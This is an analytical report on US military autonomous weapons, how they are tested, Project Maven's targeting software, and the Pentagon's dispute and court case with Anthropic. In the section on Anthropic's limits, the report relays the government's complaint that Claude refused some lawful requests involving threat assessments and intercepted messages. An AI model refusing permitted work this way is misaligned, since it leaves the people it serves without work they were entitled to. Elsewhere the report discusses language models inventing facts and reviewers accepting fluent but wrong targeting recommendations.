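Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023 to get weapons that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that the Pentagon intended to field thousands of AI-enabled vehicles by 2026. He expected the initiative to hasten decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to put in weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was then assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon under Directive 3000.09.

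In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the whole Replicator portfolio had moved from the Defense Innovation Unit, its link to commercial technology companies, to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in Special Operations Command. DAWG started with $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, Trimble reported in *Debrief*. That is about 240 times as much, and equals almost a third of the Pentagon's request for all research, development and testing in fiscal 2026. Congress had not approved the money by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

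Responsibility for the work has kept moving. In June 2026 Hegseth put DAWG under a new office for unmanned systems, which reports to his deputy. Federal Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) explains that the office also covers swarming software and defences against drones, but not the largest programmes, such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In October a Pentagon official announced that a task force in Special Operations Command was absorbing DAWG. The task force supports Project Agincourt, the team preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command.

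Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. He wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Project Agincourt's leaders aim to have it partly working by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, they wrote in November, the secretary can delegate powers he already has. The milestones listed by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, cover guidance to the forces, career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None of them concerns testing. (US Southern Command is setting up an autonomous warfare command of its own, which is a separate body.)

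### What they have fielded and how they test it

The drone office announced in November 2026 that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems since the start of the year to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems (about 19 in 20 of the total), 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed vessels, for about $782 million in total. These figures don't show how many of the systems contain learned software or how well any of them worked.

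US Central Command has confirmed the first American use of cheap attack drones in combat, against Iran, according to Shephard Media's *First confirmed US one‑way drone strike on Iran sharpens Pentagon UAV expansion*. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not written for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief.

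The directive's testing rules still apply to these drones unless the Pentagon's new waiver board waives them. The drone office decides whether each of its programmes advances, and it can stop any system from reaching troops. That power is valuable, but the office also has to deliver drones quickly. Its director, Owen West, also leads Project Agincourt. He is in the same position as the programme manager with a schedule to keep, but on a much larger scale.

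The most detailed public account of testing covers the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy small attack drones through competitions called gauntlets. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a qualifying round in Michigan, where 49 companies brought 20 drones each for long-range strikes and close-quarters attacks. Companies in the main event had to bring 120 drones each and fly them at night and in built-up areas. The Pentagon bought 30,000 drones after the first gauntlet, and vendors in the second share orders for 60,000.

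A trial with 120 drones is large enough to estimate a hit rate but too small to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If 84 of them hit, the rate is 70%, within about 8 percentage points, which is enough to separate good drones from poor ones. But if one drone in 200 strikes the wrong object, there is a 55% chance that none of the 120 will do so. Among 60,000 drones, the same rate would mean about 300 wrong strikes.

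Drones are also arriving before enough soldiers can fly them. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's part of the programme, said in September 2026 that the Army had fielded 10,000 drones and was fielding 30,000 more, but still had to qualify pilots in its squads. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* says training matters particularly where an enemy is jamming. The shortage of trained pilots makes faults harder to find in use, because a beginner's mistake and a software error can look the same in a report of a lost drone.

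### The Navy's drone boats

Three Navy trials in 2025 better illustrate what goes wrong when new autonomous systems first operate together. In May the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their commands and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore.

This account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Shelby Holliday and colleagues, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Journal had seen a follow-up report in which four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

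The launch involved thirty boats, but probably fewer stopped. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same investigation, puts the number that stopped at over a dozen. Anduril's account refers to several boats.

On 23 June a small boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the towing boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction was responsible (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

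In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled, and a second one hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision for an investigation that Dawn published as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both the capsizing and the collision.

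| Trial | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| May | Boats rejected commands and idled | A fault in the autonomy software, or in how someone had configured it |
| June | A drone under tow started its engine | An inadvertent command, with software and human error (one anonymous source) |
| July | A boat hit another that had stalled | Software and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and outside autonomy software (one anonymous source) |

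None of these accounts attributes the failures to a learned component. The faults were in control software, the connections between different companies' products, and procedure. A rule that crews must disconnect a drone's engine before towing it could have prevented the capsizing, whatever caused the command. Better recognition software might have helped in July if the moving boat was steering itself and should have detected the stalled one, but that is unclear from the public accounts.

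The idling in May resembles the behaviour of the fallback controllers described earlier. Stopping is a reasonable response when a boat cannot interpret its commands, and it would usually be safe for one boat in open water, but a dozen motionless boats were a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for the whole group and account for every boat using it at once.

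That case is more likely than it sounds, because boats with the same software can fail together. If each of the 30 boats had an independent 5% chance of stopping, the chance of more than a dozen stopping in the same trial would be less than one in a billion, so a shared fault is a far better explanation. For the same reason, a trial in which all 30 boats kept running would have been much weaker evidence than 30 independent tests, and closer to a single test of the shared software.

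After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software was at fault. Toby Magsig, who oversees L3Harris's autonomy products, said the company stood behind the software's "safety, integrity and capability". The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment on the incidents.

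Anduril replied at length to the wider criticism. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company wrote, "We do fail … a lot," and described the failures as a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. It said large trials exist to expose problems between systems built on different assumptions, and that it had fixed the boats' software before testing resumed. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested to Semafor that established companies were trying to undermine a competitor.

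Much of this reply is fair. Tests are meant to expose faults, and a company whose products never fail in tests is probably not testing them hard enough. But outsiders cannot judge the failures without knowing how many trials there were, since two crashes in ten flights would call for a different decision than two in 1,000. A company spokesperson told Reuters that Anduril's Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. The four sailors also complained, more narrowly, that the configuration needed vetting before anyone took more risks with it, and the total number of tests elsewhere does not address that complaint.

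American interest in drone boats often stems from Ukraine's success at sea, but that success is weak evidence that the American boats will work. Reuters notes that Ukraine's boats are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each.

### How terminal guidance works

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Most depend on a radio link to an operator, and the link is often at its worst close to the target. The drone is flying low, so hills and buildings block the signal, and the enemy may have a jammer near the vehicle it wants to protect. With terminal guidance, software on the drone flies the last part of the attack:

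1. The operator flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen.
2. The software stores the target's appearance. In each new video frame, it searches near the last position for the best match.
3. It steers to keep the match in the middle of the picture until impact, even if the link fails.
4. The crew sends back whatever video it received, along with footage from any second drone that was watching.
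5. Developers label the footage, retrain the software and send an update to the units.

Some trackers only compare patterns of pixels from one frame to the next. Others have learned what vehicles look like, and can follow a tank as it turns and shows a different side. Retraining applies to this second kind.

The American directive would class this drone as semi-autonomous. Its software only has to follow the chosen target, which is easier than finding a launcher among 2,000 vehicles, but the software must still be very reliable.

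Suppose that jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres per second (the figures are invented). The software then has to guide the drone without the operator for 15 seconds. At 30 frames a second, it has to find the target 450 times. If each frame carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the target permanently, the drone stays on target to the end in 0.999⁴⁵⁰, or 64%, of attacks. If the enemy gets a stronger jammer that cuts the link at 600 metres, this falls to 41% with the same tracker.

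Real losses of the target are not independent, because they cluster when smoke or a tree hides it. A good tracker can often find the target again afterwards, but it can also find the wrong object. If a bus passes in front of the tank, the best match in the next frame may be the bus, and the operator can no longer see the picture or call off the attack.

### Reading a hit rate

Anduril says that electronic warfare early in the conflict left many drones in Ukraine with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. The company had a reason to stress how hard the conditions were, because it was explaining why its own Altius and Ghost drones had struggled there. The figure is not for AI-guided drones, and Anduril doesn't say whether it is a share of all drones launched or of those that reached a target.

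That choice can change a comparison completely. In the following invented example, guidance helps only after the drone has reached its target.

| | Flown by hand | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 100 | 100 |
| Reached a target | 40 | 40 |
| Hit it | 12 | 32 |

Guided drones hit 80% of the targets they reached, compared with 30% for drones flown by hand. As a share of all launches, the rates were 32% and 12%. By either measure, the hit rate with guidance was about 2.7 times as high. If a manufacturer compared the 80% of targets reached with the 12% of launches, the improvement would look like almost seven times.

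The two groups of attacks also have to be alike. If the best crews receive the guided drones first, or crews save them for tanks in the open, some of the improvement comes from the crew or the target. An army could avoid this by choosing at random which drone to launch at each target. With 200 launches of each kind, it could measure a gain of 20 percentage points to within about 8 points. In a war fought with so many drones, it could collect this evidence quickly and without launching any extra.

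Even with terminal guidance available, most drones still depended on a link to their operators in 2026. CSIS wrote that year that most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats would be useless without this link. It also wrote that all of them relied on it continuously to fly, find targets and fire, which is too strong because a drone with terminal guidance can finish an attack alone. But even this drone needs the link to reach its target and to let the operator choose it, so an enemy who jams the link early enough can still defeat it.

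### What combat tests well

Hegseth said in his September speech that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Some supporters of this approach go further and treat combat as the best validation a weapon can have. They have a good case on realism, because combat tests a weapon in the exact conditions of its use. DARPA pays a red team to imitate an opponent in SABER, while weapons in Ukraine face a real one that changes its methods whenever it finds something that works.

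Ukrainian personnel told Reuters that Anduril's reconnaissance drone, Ghost, struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Anduril says it kept engineers in Ukraine to watch the drone in use, collect data and install updates, and then substantially redesigned it. According to the company, the redesigned drone, Ghost-X, later met new standards in Ukraine and in American government jamming tests. Only Anduril reports the improvement, but both the company and Ukrainian users describe the original weakness, which earlier testing had either missed or underestimated.

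A test range could have revealed some of this, because satellite jamming was a known threat. But realistic jamming is hard to arrange at home because it can disrupt aircraft and phones. The US Army is working with the Federal Aviation Administration on how soldiers can train with it safely. Even a good range would not reproduce the mixture of jamming, weather and camouflage that a Ukrainian crew will face the following week.

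### What combat records badly

To learn from a strike, engineers have to know what happened. An attack drone destroys itself, and its video goes through the link that the enemy is jamming, so the recording may stop just when the software takes over. Unless a second drone is watching, the engineers then have no pictures of the part of the flight they most need to check.

The missing footage is unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that 1,000 guided drones attack and 600 hit their targets. A second drone films three-quarters of the hits, because crews like to confirm them and burning vehicles are easy to find, but only a quarter of the misses. The developers then see 450 hits and 100 misses, so the hit rate appears to be 82% instead of 60%. If they retrain the software on this footage, most of it will show clear views and easy targets, which the software already handled, and the smoke and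 trees that caused the misses will again be rare.

Mistaken strikes are even harder to count. A burning car and a burning military vehicle can look alike from above, and a crew that marked a tank may report hitting it even if the drone struck something else. People on the ground may know what was hit, but they are often on the other side of the front line and cannot tell the developers.

Suppose a new version of the software strikes the wrong object in 1% of attacks, and crews notice one in four of these mistakes. It would take about 1,200 attacks to have a 95% chance of noticing a mistake, and by then the drones would have struck about 12 wrong objects. If units launch 1,000 drones a week and the correction takes two weeks, they would strike about 20 more. On a range where cameras film every attack, about 300 attacks would give the same chance of noticing a mistake, and the three or so wrong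 objects struck would be empty vehicles. But range tests would reveal the fault only if the range contained whatever causes it, and combat has the advantage of already containing it.

Results from one war may also not apply to the next. Developers have corrected the software many times after seeing how it performed over Ukrainian fields, but they have not done so at sea or in an Asian city. An army that buys it because it is "combat-proven" faces the same distribution shift as the army that used its launcher recogniser in the forest.

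### Who bears the errors

Soldiers who use an unproven drone accept some of the risk and get some of the benefit, but a civilian driver whose car the software mistakes for a military truck never agreed to the risk. In a medical trial, researchers have to ask each participant for consent and stop if the treatment does too much harm. Nobody can ask the people near a front line for consent, and the harm to them often goes uncounted.

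Ukraine has a strong case for fielding drones before they are fully validated. It is defending its own territory, and the alternative to an imperfect drone may be an artillery shell that cannot follow its target, or no weapon. If so, waiting for better evidence would also lead to deaths, including those of civilians. An army preparing for a war that may be years away has a weaker case, because it has time to test first.

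Anduril cited the view that an 85% solution today is far better than a 100% solution that comes too late. Whether that is right depends on what happens in the other 15% of cases. The army can replace a drone that crashes in a field for a few thousand dollars, but the case for fielding it early is weaker if it could hit a bus and kill civilians.

The argument for correcting weapons in combat is therefore much better for some weapons than for others.

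| Weapon and setting | What a mistake may hit | How well crews can record it | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor against attack drones, over the sea or empty land | Nothing, or another drone | Well, because they soon learn whether the attacker got through | Strong |
| Terminal guidance on an empty stretch of front | Fields, wrecks, sometimes friendly troops | Fairly well, if a second drone films | Fairly strong |
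| Terminal guidance near a town | Civilian vehicles, homes | Badly | Weak |
| Drone that hunts launchers far behind the front | Trucks, buses | Very badly, since nobody is watching | Very weak |
| Automatic defence against ballistic missiles | Friendly aircraft | Well, but each war provides few engagements | Weak |

Most of the systems delivered to Central Command in 2026 were counter-drone weapons, so many of them may belong in the top row. But the category is broad, and a weapon that is safe over empty desert can endanger airliners or drop debris on people when used near a city.

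An army could also move down the table in stages. It might first use new guidance software only where civilians have left, with a second drone filming every attack. If 300 attacks produced no wrong strike, the rate of wrong strikes in those conditions would be below about 1%, and commanders could decide whether that was low enough to allow the software closer to a village. Each update would need to pass at least a set of regression tests before the army applied the previous version's record to it. This would be slower than sending every new version to every unit, but much faster than a conventional test programme.

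For some weapons, testing before use is safer and more informative than correcting them in use. Michael told the Senate hearing that the United States wants drones that look for mines by themselves in the Strait of Hormuz. A false alarm from such a drone wastes some time, but a missed mine stays unrecorded until a ship strikes it. The Navy could first lay 300 dummy mines in similar water and count how many the drones miss.

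## Project Maven: from image recognition to language models

Project Maven's software runs in headquarters rather than aboard the drones and boats described above. It helps staff find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. By 2026 its main product, the Maven Smart System, combined this object detection with many other data sources and with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary English. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that the number of users had roughly doubled since January to over 100,000.

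### Finding objects in drone video

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, some of it went unwatched.

In 2015, networks built by Microsoft and Google mislabelled fewer than 5% of the photographs in ImageNet, a public collection, while people mislabelled 5.1%. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who set up Maven, told the Center for Public Integrity that this helped convince officials that "machines could be better at object detection". Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who started ImageNet, said more cautiously that the networks had done very well on "that particular task, with that particular data set". A truck filmed through haze from a drone looks little like a truck in an ordinary photograph, so the ImageNet score was weak evidence about how Maven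 would perform.

Google was Maven's first main partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

The military began using Maven's detectors in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, eight months after the project started. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes this date from journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and adds that the number of strikes the detectors assisted is still classified.

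### From sensor to strike

Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The Maven Smart System puts the data on one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. For a target that appears during an operation, the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and listening stations send in their data.
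2. Detectors mark possible targets with yellow boxes. Blue outlines show friendly forces and areas that nobody may strike.
3. **An analyst decides** whether each label is right.
4. **A user decides** which object to treat as a target. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. **A commander decides** whether to strike and with what, and a user sends the order from the same screen.
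6. Analysts and software use new images to judge the damage.

Planned strikes involve more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes intelligence staff who build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. Specialists then match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target.

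Several people can approve a target without checking it independently, because they may all rely on the same database entry. Some intelligence reports may also lose their first human check. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. He said no people would take part in producing or sending those reports. Unless the receiving headquarters adds its own check, the first person to look at such a report may be someone deciding what to strike.

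### How accurate the detectors are

The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks.

These figures, like the launcher recogniser's score, are hard to apply elsewhere without knowing the mix of objects, sensors, ground and weather in the tests. Maven may have scored far above 60% in clear desert and far below it in snow or woodland. A single percentage also doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms.

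For Maven, it is more useful to compare analysts working with the software to analysts working without it. Suppose analysts accept the software's label without checking it in half the cases and judge the other half themselves. If the 2024 figures hold in both halves, the combined accuracy is 72%, which is worse than the 84% analysts achieve alone. Analysts who use the software only to decide where to look could do better than 84%, because they would spend less time on empty ground.

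The same corps also measured speed. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing rigour or the quality of judgement. The exercise supports the claim about speed, but CSIS gives no error rate to back the claim about judgement.

The detectors may have improved a great deal since 2024, but War on the Rocks points out that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

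### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks states that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven platform to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign. That is an average of about 340 a day, so the first day was unusually busy. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a matching White House count from April, and reports that senior officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons.

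Claude's role is less certain, since Stanley did not mention it in Harper's account. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, says Claude did not recommend targets, but helped Maven's other parts work together and made them easier to use. Both accounts may be right if "the system" in the first means Maven as a whole.

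The figure of 1,000 is also a count of targets struck. If the software suggested only hundreds, people must have chosen many of the rest by other means, and the War on the Rocks sentence overstates Claude's role.

The testing required depends on Claude's role. If Claude only passed an analyst's question to another program and reported the answer, testers would need to check that it did so faithfully. If it ranked the targets, they would need to compare its rankings with those of experienced staff, which is much harder.

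The figures from Iran measure pace. Stanley called the result "magic on the battlefield", but neither his remarks nor the White House count shows how many of the 13,000 targets were what the planners believed them to be.

### Two strikes on civilians

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Defense One reported in March on the preliminary finding that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

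These accounts are evidence that an outdated record was the cause. They do not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target, that Claude handled the record, or that anyone using Maven had newer images on the screen. Defense One infers that Maven let the military select targets faster than people could check them. That is plausible, but the record had been wrong for at least nine years, and people selecting targets slowly by hand could have relied on it too. Maven's logs might settle the question if they show who checked the target, for how long and against which images.

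Software might have prevented the strike by comparing every database entry with recent images and listing those where a new wall or playground had appeared. A computer could do that for thousands of sites before a war begins. Better detection would not have helped, because a detector can correctly find a building whether it is a barracks or a school.

The software's role is clearer in a strike near Barisha, Syria, in 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

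If Barakat is right, this was a wrongful attack that began with a correct detection. An accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success because there was a vehicle, but the detector could not identify who was inside. The commander had to judge that, and the yellow box may have made the vehicle seem more suspicious than it was.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. Without knowing which strikes Maven assisted, outsiders cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign.

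### What language models change for testers

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, under an arrangement Palantir announced in November 2024. According to CSIS, language models can answer analysts' questions, summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. That would make targeting fifty times faster overall, but the official gave no figure for accuracy.

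An image recogniser has one task, so testers can count its errors. A language model in Maven has many tasks, and a good score for summarising documents is little evidence that it ranks targets well. Users can also build their own assistants on the platform, so some tasks may not exist until after the tests. In their paper on command-post agents, Richard and colleagues argue that testers can still support narrow claims. They suggest defining the missions an AI agent may take on and enforcing limits while it runs. For Maven, that could mean blocking any untested use.

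A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Suppose a model wrongly approves a certain hospital as a target in one run out of ten. A tester who runs the case once has a 90% chance of missing the error, and needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Engineers can switch off the randomness, but slightly rewording the question may still change the answer.

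Errors build up when a model works through a long task, because it uses each result in the next step. If each step is right 98% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, a 20-step task succeeds only 67% of the time. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" of the agents. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent with a memory can change from one week to the next without an update, much as the learning jammers did, and recommend giving test evidence an expiry date.

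Language models also sometimes invent facts. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a public test on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those rates may not apply to Maven, where a model can look things up in military documents, and newer models may do better. But the rates vary so widely that the Pentagon would need to test each model on military tasks.

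### When the vendor changes

By September 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Claude in Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. User satisfaction and speed don't establish accuracy, because an analyst may prefer a model that answers quickly and clearly even if it is wrong more often.

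Any record Claude built up in the opening weeks of the Iran war does not carry over to its replacements. Testers could compare the models fairly by using a few hundred past cases with known answers as regression tests.

Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. A second model can take over if the first fails or falls behind, but each model needs its own tests. In May the Pentagon increased the number of vendors approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each vendor releases four versions a year, there will be 32 to test. A 600-question test takes 100 hours of expert checking, as calculated earlier, so testing every version on a single kind of task would take 3,200 hours a year, or roughly two people's full-time work. That workload is manageable, but War on the Rocks says the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff to match,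 and the 30-day target for adopting new models makes it harder to catch up.

### How long a reviewer has

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people checked the targets in Iran. If 20 people did, as many as in the 18th Airborne Corps cell, and each worked 12 hours without a break, they would have had 240 hours in total for 1,000 targets. That is about 14 minutes per target, or 7 if two people had to check each one.

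| Reviewers | Targets in a day | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 5,000 | 3 minutes |
| 83 | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours |

The second row uses Project Maven's claimed acceleration of targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. Whitworth has also said that Maven can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. With ten reviewers on duty at a time, each has 36 seconds per recommendation.

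The calculation probably makes the first day in Iran look more hurried than it was. Staff prepare many fixed targets, such as bases and headquarters, long before a war, so they may have checked some of the 1,000 over months. The calculation applies better to targets that appear during the fighting. But an early check can go out of date, so someone still has to recheck the target shortly before the strike.

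Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but it is probably not enough to discover that a building has changed hands, unless the software has already put old and new images side by side.

The time Maven saves can go towards judging each target more carefully, as a supporter could argue, or towards handling more targets. Suppose an analyst used to spend 58 minutes collecting data on a target and 2 minutes judging it, close to Cukor's proportions. If Maven cuts the collecting to 10 minutes, she can spend 50 minutes on judgement, or keep to 2 minutes and handle five targets an hour instead of one. Commanders decide which, and officials describing the Iran campaign have mostly praised the number of targets.

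Reviewers under time pressure may also accept recommendations too readily. War on the Rocks warns that language models make this more likely because their recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates. When a detector draws a yellow box, the analyst still has to supply the reasons for a strike. A language model can supply those reasons too, and its recommendation may be just as well written when it is wrong.

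Testers can measure this effect by giving one group of analysts only the evidence for 500 possible targets and a second group the same evidence with the model's recommendations. Suppose 50 of the recommendations are wrong, and the first group rejects 40 of those targets while the second rejects only 25. Reading the recommendations has then caused 15 extra mistakes. At 1,000 recommendations a day with the same share wrong, reviewers who read them would let through 50 bad targets, compared with 20 if they saw only the evidence.

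### Anthropic's limits on use

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. That September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". In a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Talks broke down in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and on 4 March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

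The company argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that takes neither side on this point. The company objected to mass surveillance on privacy grounds, which better accuracy would not address.

The department argued that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes", so that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use it. It also questioned Claude's reliability, because Claude might refuse a lawful task when a commander needed it. According to the court record, Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain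 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about how far the limits reached. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the company's filing. He may have meant other terms of service, but his remarks don't make this clear.

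An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what its armed forces may lawfully do, and a commander needs to know before a mission what the software will refuse. But a use can be lawful even if the software isn't good enough for it. Tests could support or refute Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive already requires such tests for any autonomous weapon. Testers could also count how many of a large set of legitimate requests the software refuses, just as they count the objects an image recogniser misses.

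The company's argument should weaken as models improve, so a limit tied to a test result would be easier to defend than a permanent one. A supplier's refusal also gives limited protection if other suppliers accept the Pentagon's terms.

### The legal position

The Pentagon issued its designation under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation issued under the law that focuses on hostile sabotage. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had violated the company's right to free speech.

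On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

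During the case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any other AI supplier that trains and updates a model has the same power, even if its contract sets no limits on use. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by testing each update before installing it.

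Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.
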